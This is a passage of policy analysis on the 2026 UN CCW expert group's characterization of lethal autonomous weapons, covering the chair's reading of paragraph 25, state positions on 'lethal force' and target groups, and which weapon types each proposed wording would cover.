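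Supporters of "lethal" had often said they wanted to avoid covering ordinary weapons. Clause A addresses that concern more directly, because its test is who chose the target. But its effect depended on how states read "group of targets". The ICRC feared that a commander could specify "tanks in general", let the weapon choose which ones to hit, and claim that the weapon was not a LAWS. It therefore wanted "group of specific targets". In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's version would treat every member as an individual target and make the word "group" unnecessary.

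Brazil raised a different problem, the delay between assigning a target and striking it. A loitering munition, which circles while it searches, might spend hours or days looking for the specific target its operator assigned, and the situation around the target could change completely before the strike. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The chair's revision required the operator to determine "the moment of engagement".

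Pakistan considered this the most important improvement in the revised text. Singapore and India objected that nobody can know in advance exactly when some existing weapons will strike. Singapore mentioned missiles and torpedoes, and India mentioned cruise missiles. Turkey warned that weapons with human-selected targets would become LAWS merely because they determined when to fire. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". In den Bosch kept both suggestions under consideration overnight.

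### The adopted report

Paragraph 25 was still unsettled on September 3. As delegations began going through the revised report, In den Bosch asked them not to discuss that paragraph because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript for that day, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Before the GGE adopted the report, he read an understanding of the paragraph into the record, according to another United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of", he said, "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". He said the characterization did not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose it was designed for, and that the GGE had considered but not adopted proposals based on either. He added that delegations should read the opening sentence and clause B together.

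The chair also settled the argument about groups of targets. A "specific group" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the characterization. This answered the ICRC's concern about tanks, although the chair kept his word order.

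In den Bosch invited comments, and only Turkey spoke. Its delegate said she would not discuss paragraph 25, though she later recorded Turkey's view that the characterization was descriptive and open to future change. No delegation disputed the understanding at that point. The other delegations' silence does not prove that they agreed with every word, but a state that later claimed paragraph 25 contained a design test would have to explain why it had not objected.

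The result therefore went most clearly against the governments that wanted a test based on design, above all China. Israel and India had also preferred "designed to", but less was at stake for India. Pakistan got the reading it had asked for, which depends on a weapon's capability rather than the outcome of a particular attack. The United Kingdom and the others who wanted "can" got the same idea in stronger words. Russia's original demand that a death must occur conflicts with the chair's statement, but its later argument about potential does not.

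The statement does not show whether the United States, India and Israel got "with lethal force" into the opening sentence, because in den Bosch did not quote the sentence and "the manner of engagement" could refer to either "with lethal force" or "with force". The wording adopted for paragraph 25 therefore remains unconfirmed, including the condition about time in clause A. UNODA (2026) lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the drafts of July 7 and September 3 and the chair's paragraph of August 31. Those earlier texts do not establish the adopted wording, because in den Bosch was still reconsidering the paragraph on September 3.

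Accounts also differ on the date. In den Bosch gave it as Friday, September 4, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an agreement on Saturday. This is probably because he had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", which in diplomacy means treating a late meeting as part of the same day.

### Toward the Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, planned for November 16 to 20. The week after the report was adopted, In den Bosch presented it to the preparatory committee, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The GGE recommended that the conference consider and endorse the set of elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. It did not recommend negotiating a treaty.

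Seventy-six states nevertheless supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but a new mandate needed consensus.

Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was "quite below our expectations". It complained that the GGE had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

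Russia welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it. But Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey had said before the adoption that the GGE's work should not be a step toward a legally binding instrument. China and the United Kingdom called for a new mandate but did not specify that it should be for a treaty.

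This disagreement mattered as much to the dispute over "lethal" as the wording of paragraph 25 did. Switzerland and Mexico had accepted a working characterization partly because they expected to revisit it in negotiations, and without negotiations they would have no obvious occasion to do so. The conference's provisional agenda still used the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The September statements predate the November conference, so its decision on the elements, the terms of any new mandate and the identity of any state that blocked treaty negotiations remain unconfirmed.

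## Which weapons each wording would cover

The choice between "with force" and "with lethal force" affects fewer weapons than one might expect from the debate in Geneva, because most machines that can wreck a vehicle or a radar can also kill a person and so count under either phrase. Russia's "causing death to a person" and China's "designed primarily to cause death to persons" would have excluded far more weapons, but Russia withdrew its phrase and the GGE did not adopt China's.

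### Six weapons and five wordings

Six examples show where the wordings differ. In each one, an operator switches the system on and sets an area and a type of target, and the system then picks the specific object or person itself. Some of these weapons exist, such as Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives into their source. A dagger (†) marks a result that follows directly from what a delegation said in Geneva, and the other results are inferences from the wording. The "no qualifier" column treats "lethal" as only part of the name.

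| Weapon | No qualifier | "with force" | "with lethal force" plus clause B | "causing death to a person" | "designed primarily to cause death to persons" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | In† | In | In† | Out unless someone dies† | Out† |
| Anti-tank weapon, target has a crew | In | In | In | In only if someone dies | Disputable |
| Drone interceptor | In | In | In with an explosive warhead, disputable with a net | Out unless someone dies | Out |
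| Sentry firing only less-lethal rounds | In | In | Disputable | Out unless someone dies | Out |
| System that only marks targets | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out† |
| Cyber or jamming system | Disputable | Mostly out | Mostly out | Out unless someone dies | Out |

In den Bosch's closing statement tied the adopted paragraph to what a system "is capable of". The weapons it covers should therefore match either the "with force" or the "with lethal force" column, depending on which phrase the GGE adopted.

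A warhead that can destroy a radar can also kill a technician standing next to it, so a radar-hunting weapon uses lethal force even when nobody is nearby. Under Russia's phrase, whether the definition covered the weapon would depend on how close the technician was to the radar.

China's phrase could exclude even anti-tank weapons. Norway warned on the morning of August 31 that a design test would reduce the category to anti-personnel systems, according to the United Nations transcript. An anti-tank weapon might not count as anti-personnel. It often kills the crew, but its manufacturer can truthfully say that it built the weapon to destroy tanks.

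China's own example, a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, is excluded even without a design test, because the system has to "engage" a target, and marking something is not engaging it in the ordinary military sense. If a flare lands on a soldier and kills him, the system still never selected him. But a drone that marks vehicles for a launcher, which then fires without anyone's decision, forms a LAWS together with the launcher, because the text covers components that work together. Australia said the aim was not to capture decision-support systems that only provide information to a LAWS, but that line will be hard to draw in a network.

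Cyber and jamming systems are hard to classify under every wording except China's. Ireland observed that some non-kinetic targeting involves no force, so "with force" would probably exclude a jammer that blocks a radio link for ten minutes. Malware that destroys a generator is less clear, because it does physical damage by electronic means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) notes that the Pentagon's directive does not cover autonomous cyberspace systems. The directive does cover some forms of electronic attack, but exempts them from senior review.

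### Two readings of clause B

Clause B keeps a LAWS within the characterization even if it can be used without loss of life. Australia and Italy favor the narrow reading, on which the clause applies only to systems already found to be lethal. Australia said the text must capture "lethal weapons that are used in a non-lethal way".

On France's wider reading, killing, injuring and damaging are alternative effects, and any one of them is enough.

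Both readings include the radar hunter, the anti-tank weapon and an interceptor with an explosive warhead. They differ over weapons that can never kill, such as an interceptor that catches small drones in a net (ignoring the chance that a drone falls on someone). On the narrow reading, the net interceptor is not a LAWS because it lacks lethal force, so clause B does not apply to it. The wide reading includes it because it damages or disables an object.

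The wording of the clause favors the narrow reading because it starts from "a LAWS". The chair's explanations can support either reading. He told Senegal that clause B also covered systems without lethal force, but his statement before the adoption, in the United Nations transcript, referred to any system "with the mentioned capability". That phrase excludes the net interceptor if the capability is lethal force but covers it if the capability is simply force, in which case the disagreement over clause B hardly matters.

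The sentry is harder to classify because its rounds can kill, which is why manufacturers call them "less-lethal" rather than "non-lethal". If "lethal force" means any force that could kill, the sentry probably qualifies. The criminal-law meaning that in den Bosch offered Austria covers force that a reasonable person would consider *likely* to cause death or serious injury. Under that test, the answer might depend on the range and on whether the sentry aims at legs or faces. New Zealand suggested stating that "lethal" refers to a weapon's capability. That would have let people classify a weapon before anyone fired it, but it would not have specified how likely death had to be.

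### What a narrow scope would cost

A weapon built to destroy objects can still kill bystanders or strike the wrong object. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but an autonomous weapon might strike after they leave, when the bus is a civilian object again. The ICRC therefore wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

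Such a restriction would protect civilians mainly from weapons aimed at objects, so a definition limited to weapons designed to kill people would exclude most of the weapons the restriction was meant to cover. This seems the most practical reason to keep anti-materiel systems in the definition, and it does not depend on what "lethal" means in existing law.

A strict lethality requirement would also exclude weapons that injure without killing. Cuba pointed out that another paragraph of the draft dealt with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, some of which might not be lethal. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 prohibited LAWS "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A weapon that blinded people without killing them would be an obvious candidate for this prohibition, but the prohibition would not apply because the weapon would not count as a LAWS.

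A narrow scope also gives producers a reason to choose labels that keep their weapons outside the definition. A company could sell a sentry as a less-lethal system, or a drone as an anti-materiel system, and its government could accept the description. Under China's wording, that description would be evidence about the weapon's primary purpose. It should matter much less under a capability test, because an examiner can look at the warhead, the ammunition and the targets that the software recognizes.

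Labels do not account for later changes, though. Someone could replace a drone's net with a grenade in an afternoon. The December text called for states to review significant modifications to "existing LAWS", which might not cover a drone that became a LAWS only when the grenade was added. General rules on reviewing new weapons might fill that gap, but states have not all accepted the same rules.

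France said that excluding a weapon from the definition creates no "legal void", since IHL still applies. China had made the same point in 2025, but any new rules would not cover an excluded weapon. Besides the limits on area and duration, the December text would have had states test LAWS in realistic simulations, prevent them from changing their mission significantly without human intervention, and investigate incidents that might involve violations. For a system outside the definition, these measures would have been voluntary.

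The effect of excluding a system from the definition depends on what the instrument contains, and the adopted report contains less than the drafts did. Human Rights Watch found that it no longer referred to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Turkey also stated for the record that it understands the elements to create no new legal obligations. Exclusion therefore has little legal effect for now, but it would matter much more if states turned the elements into binding rules and added the measures that the ICRC wants.

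### What a wide scope would cost

Czechia gave the clearest account of the opposite risk, that a definition would cover too many weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on August 31, its delegate warned against automatically including air and missile defenses, active protection systems for vehicles and similar weapons that respond to incoming threats under severe time pressure. An active protection system may have a fraction of a second to hit an approaching rocket, so a rule that required a person to approve each shot would make it useless.

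Such weapons already exist. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, wrote that the American military had already developed, tested and deployed systems that operated autonomously across all the functions of an engagement. A wide definition therefore covers existing weapons, and governments have reason to ask what it would require of those they already rely on.

Pakistan and Chile gave the usual reply that a weapon is not illegal just because it falls within the characterization. Norway thought including close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships, would cause no difficulty because they raise no particular concerns about human control. The December text's measures on area, duration and deactivation support Norway's view, since a ship-mounted gun that its crew can switch off would easily satisfy most of them. The measures were meant for weapons such as munitions that search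 a large area for hours, which would not satisfy most of them easily.

Still, governments have to consider which rules might come later. The Holy See wanted the text to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those "whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". Existing IHL permits some incidental loss if it is not excessive, so this prohibition would rule out many currently lawful attacks on objects. The proposal had little chance of passing by consensus, but a state that owns radar-hunting munitions could reasonably see a wide definition as a step toward banning them.

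India was concerned about civilian technology because the characterization mentions "technological components" that have more peaceful uses than military ones. This is a weaker reason to insist on lethality, because the word "lethal" does not separate military components from civilian ones. The same camera and processor can guide a lethal weapon or a delivery drone. India also proposed a paragraph protecting peaceful uses, which would address the problem directly.

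Major military powers might also refuse a wide instrument altogether. Ukraine told the GGE that an instrument's effectiveness would eventually depend on "the readiness of states to accept it". But there is little evidence that a narrower definition would secure that acceptance. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the Review Conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", even after treaty supporters had dropped the requirement that the result be binding. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

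Løvold's account may not present Russia's reasons fairly, because Løvold favors a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. But the disputed words in the account concern whether to make rules at all. In September, Russia had welcomed the GGE's agreement on a report but had seen no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. A narrower scope might have helped persuade some other government, but it seems unlikely to have changed Russia's answer.

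### When a person has chosen the target

All the results so far assume that nobody chose the specific target. If the people responsible for an attack did choose it, the second sentence of clause A can exclude the system from the characterization, whatever its warhead can do. That could exclude every weapon marked "In", whereas replacing "with force" with "with lethal force" mainly affects the net interceptor and the less-lethal sentry.

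American policy makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon treats fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Suppose a commander sees a column of twelve tanks on a video feed and sends a munition against them. The munition is not a LAWS under the chair's understanding of a "specific group", apparently even if its software selects which of the twelve to hit. If the commander sends the same munition to find tanks anywhere in the next valley, it is a LAWS, although the warhead is equally lethal in both attacks.

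Pakistan said the characterization would capture "very little" if this exclusion treated a group defined by its characteristics as "specific", because commanders usually define groups that way. The chair's statement adopted Pakistan's distinction between a group that people have identified and a mere category. But to tell the two apart, an investigator would need records of what the commander saw and ordered, which a state at war might not share.

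Any timing condition in the adopted text would bring back into the definition some of the munitions that worried Brazil, which might search for an assigned target for hours or days.

The exclusion also makes rules difficult to apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. States are supposed to test and review a weapon before they deploy it, when nobody knows whether a commander will assign it a particular column to attack or a whole valley to search. The sensible solution is to apply the testing rules for LAWS to any munition that can choose its own targets, and to apply the exclusion only to particular attacks. The chair's statement emphasized capability, which fits this approach, but it did not address the point.

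### Police use

A less-lethal sentry is perhaps more likely to guard a border or a prison than a battlefield. At a border or prison, the choice between "force" and "lethal force" would make no difference, because the CCW does not cover ordinary policing.

The ICRC nevertheless counted police use among the dangers of developing anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Under human rights law, officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thought autonomous weapons would likely be incompatible with these requirements. A machine that fires at anyone who crosses a line, for example, uses force without first trying to talk to them. Rules on police use would have to come from human rights bodies, national law or a treaty outside the CCW. The adopted report connects less to these other sources of rules than the drafts did, since Human Rights Watch reports that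 its references were narrowed from international law in general to IHL.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because equipment moves between police and armies. If soldiers took a less-lethal sentry weapon from a border post and used it to guard a base during a war, the CCW would cover it. The weapon would then be a LAWS if the definition said "with force", but its owner could argue that it was not if the definition said "with lethal force".
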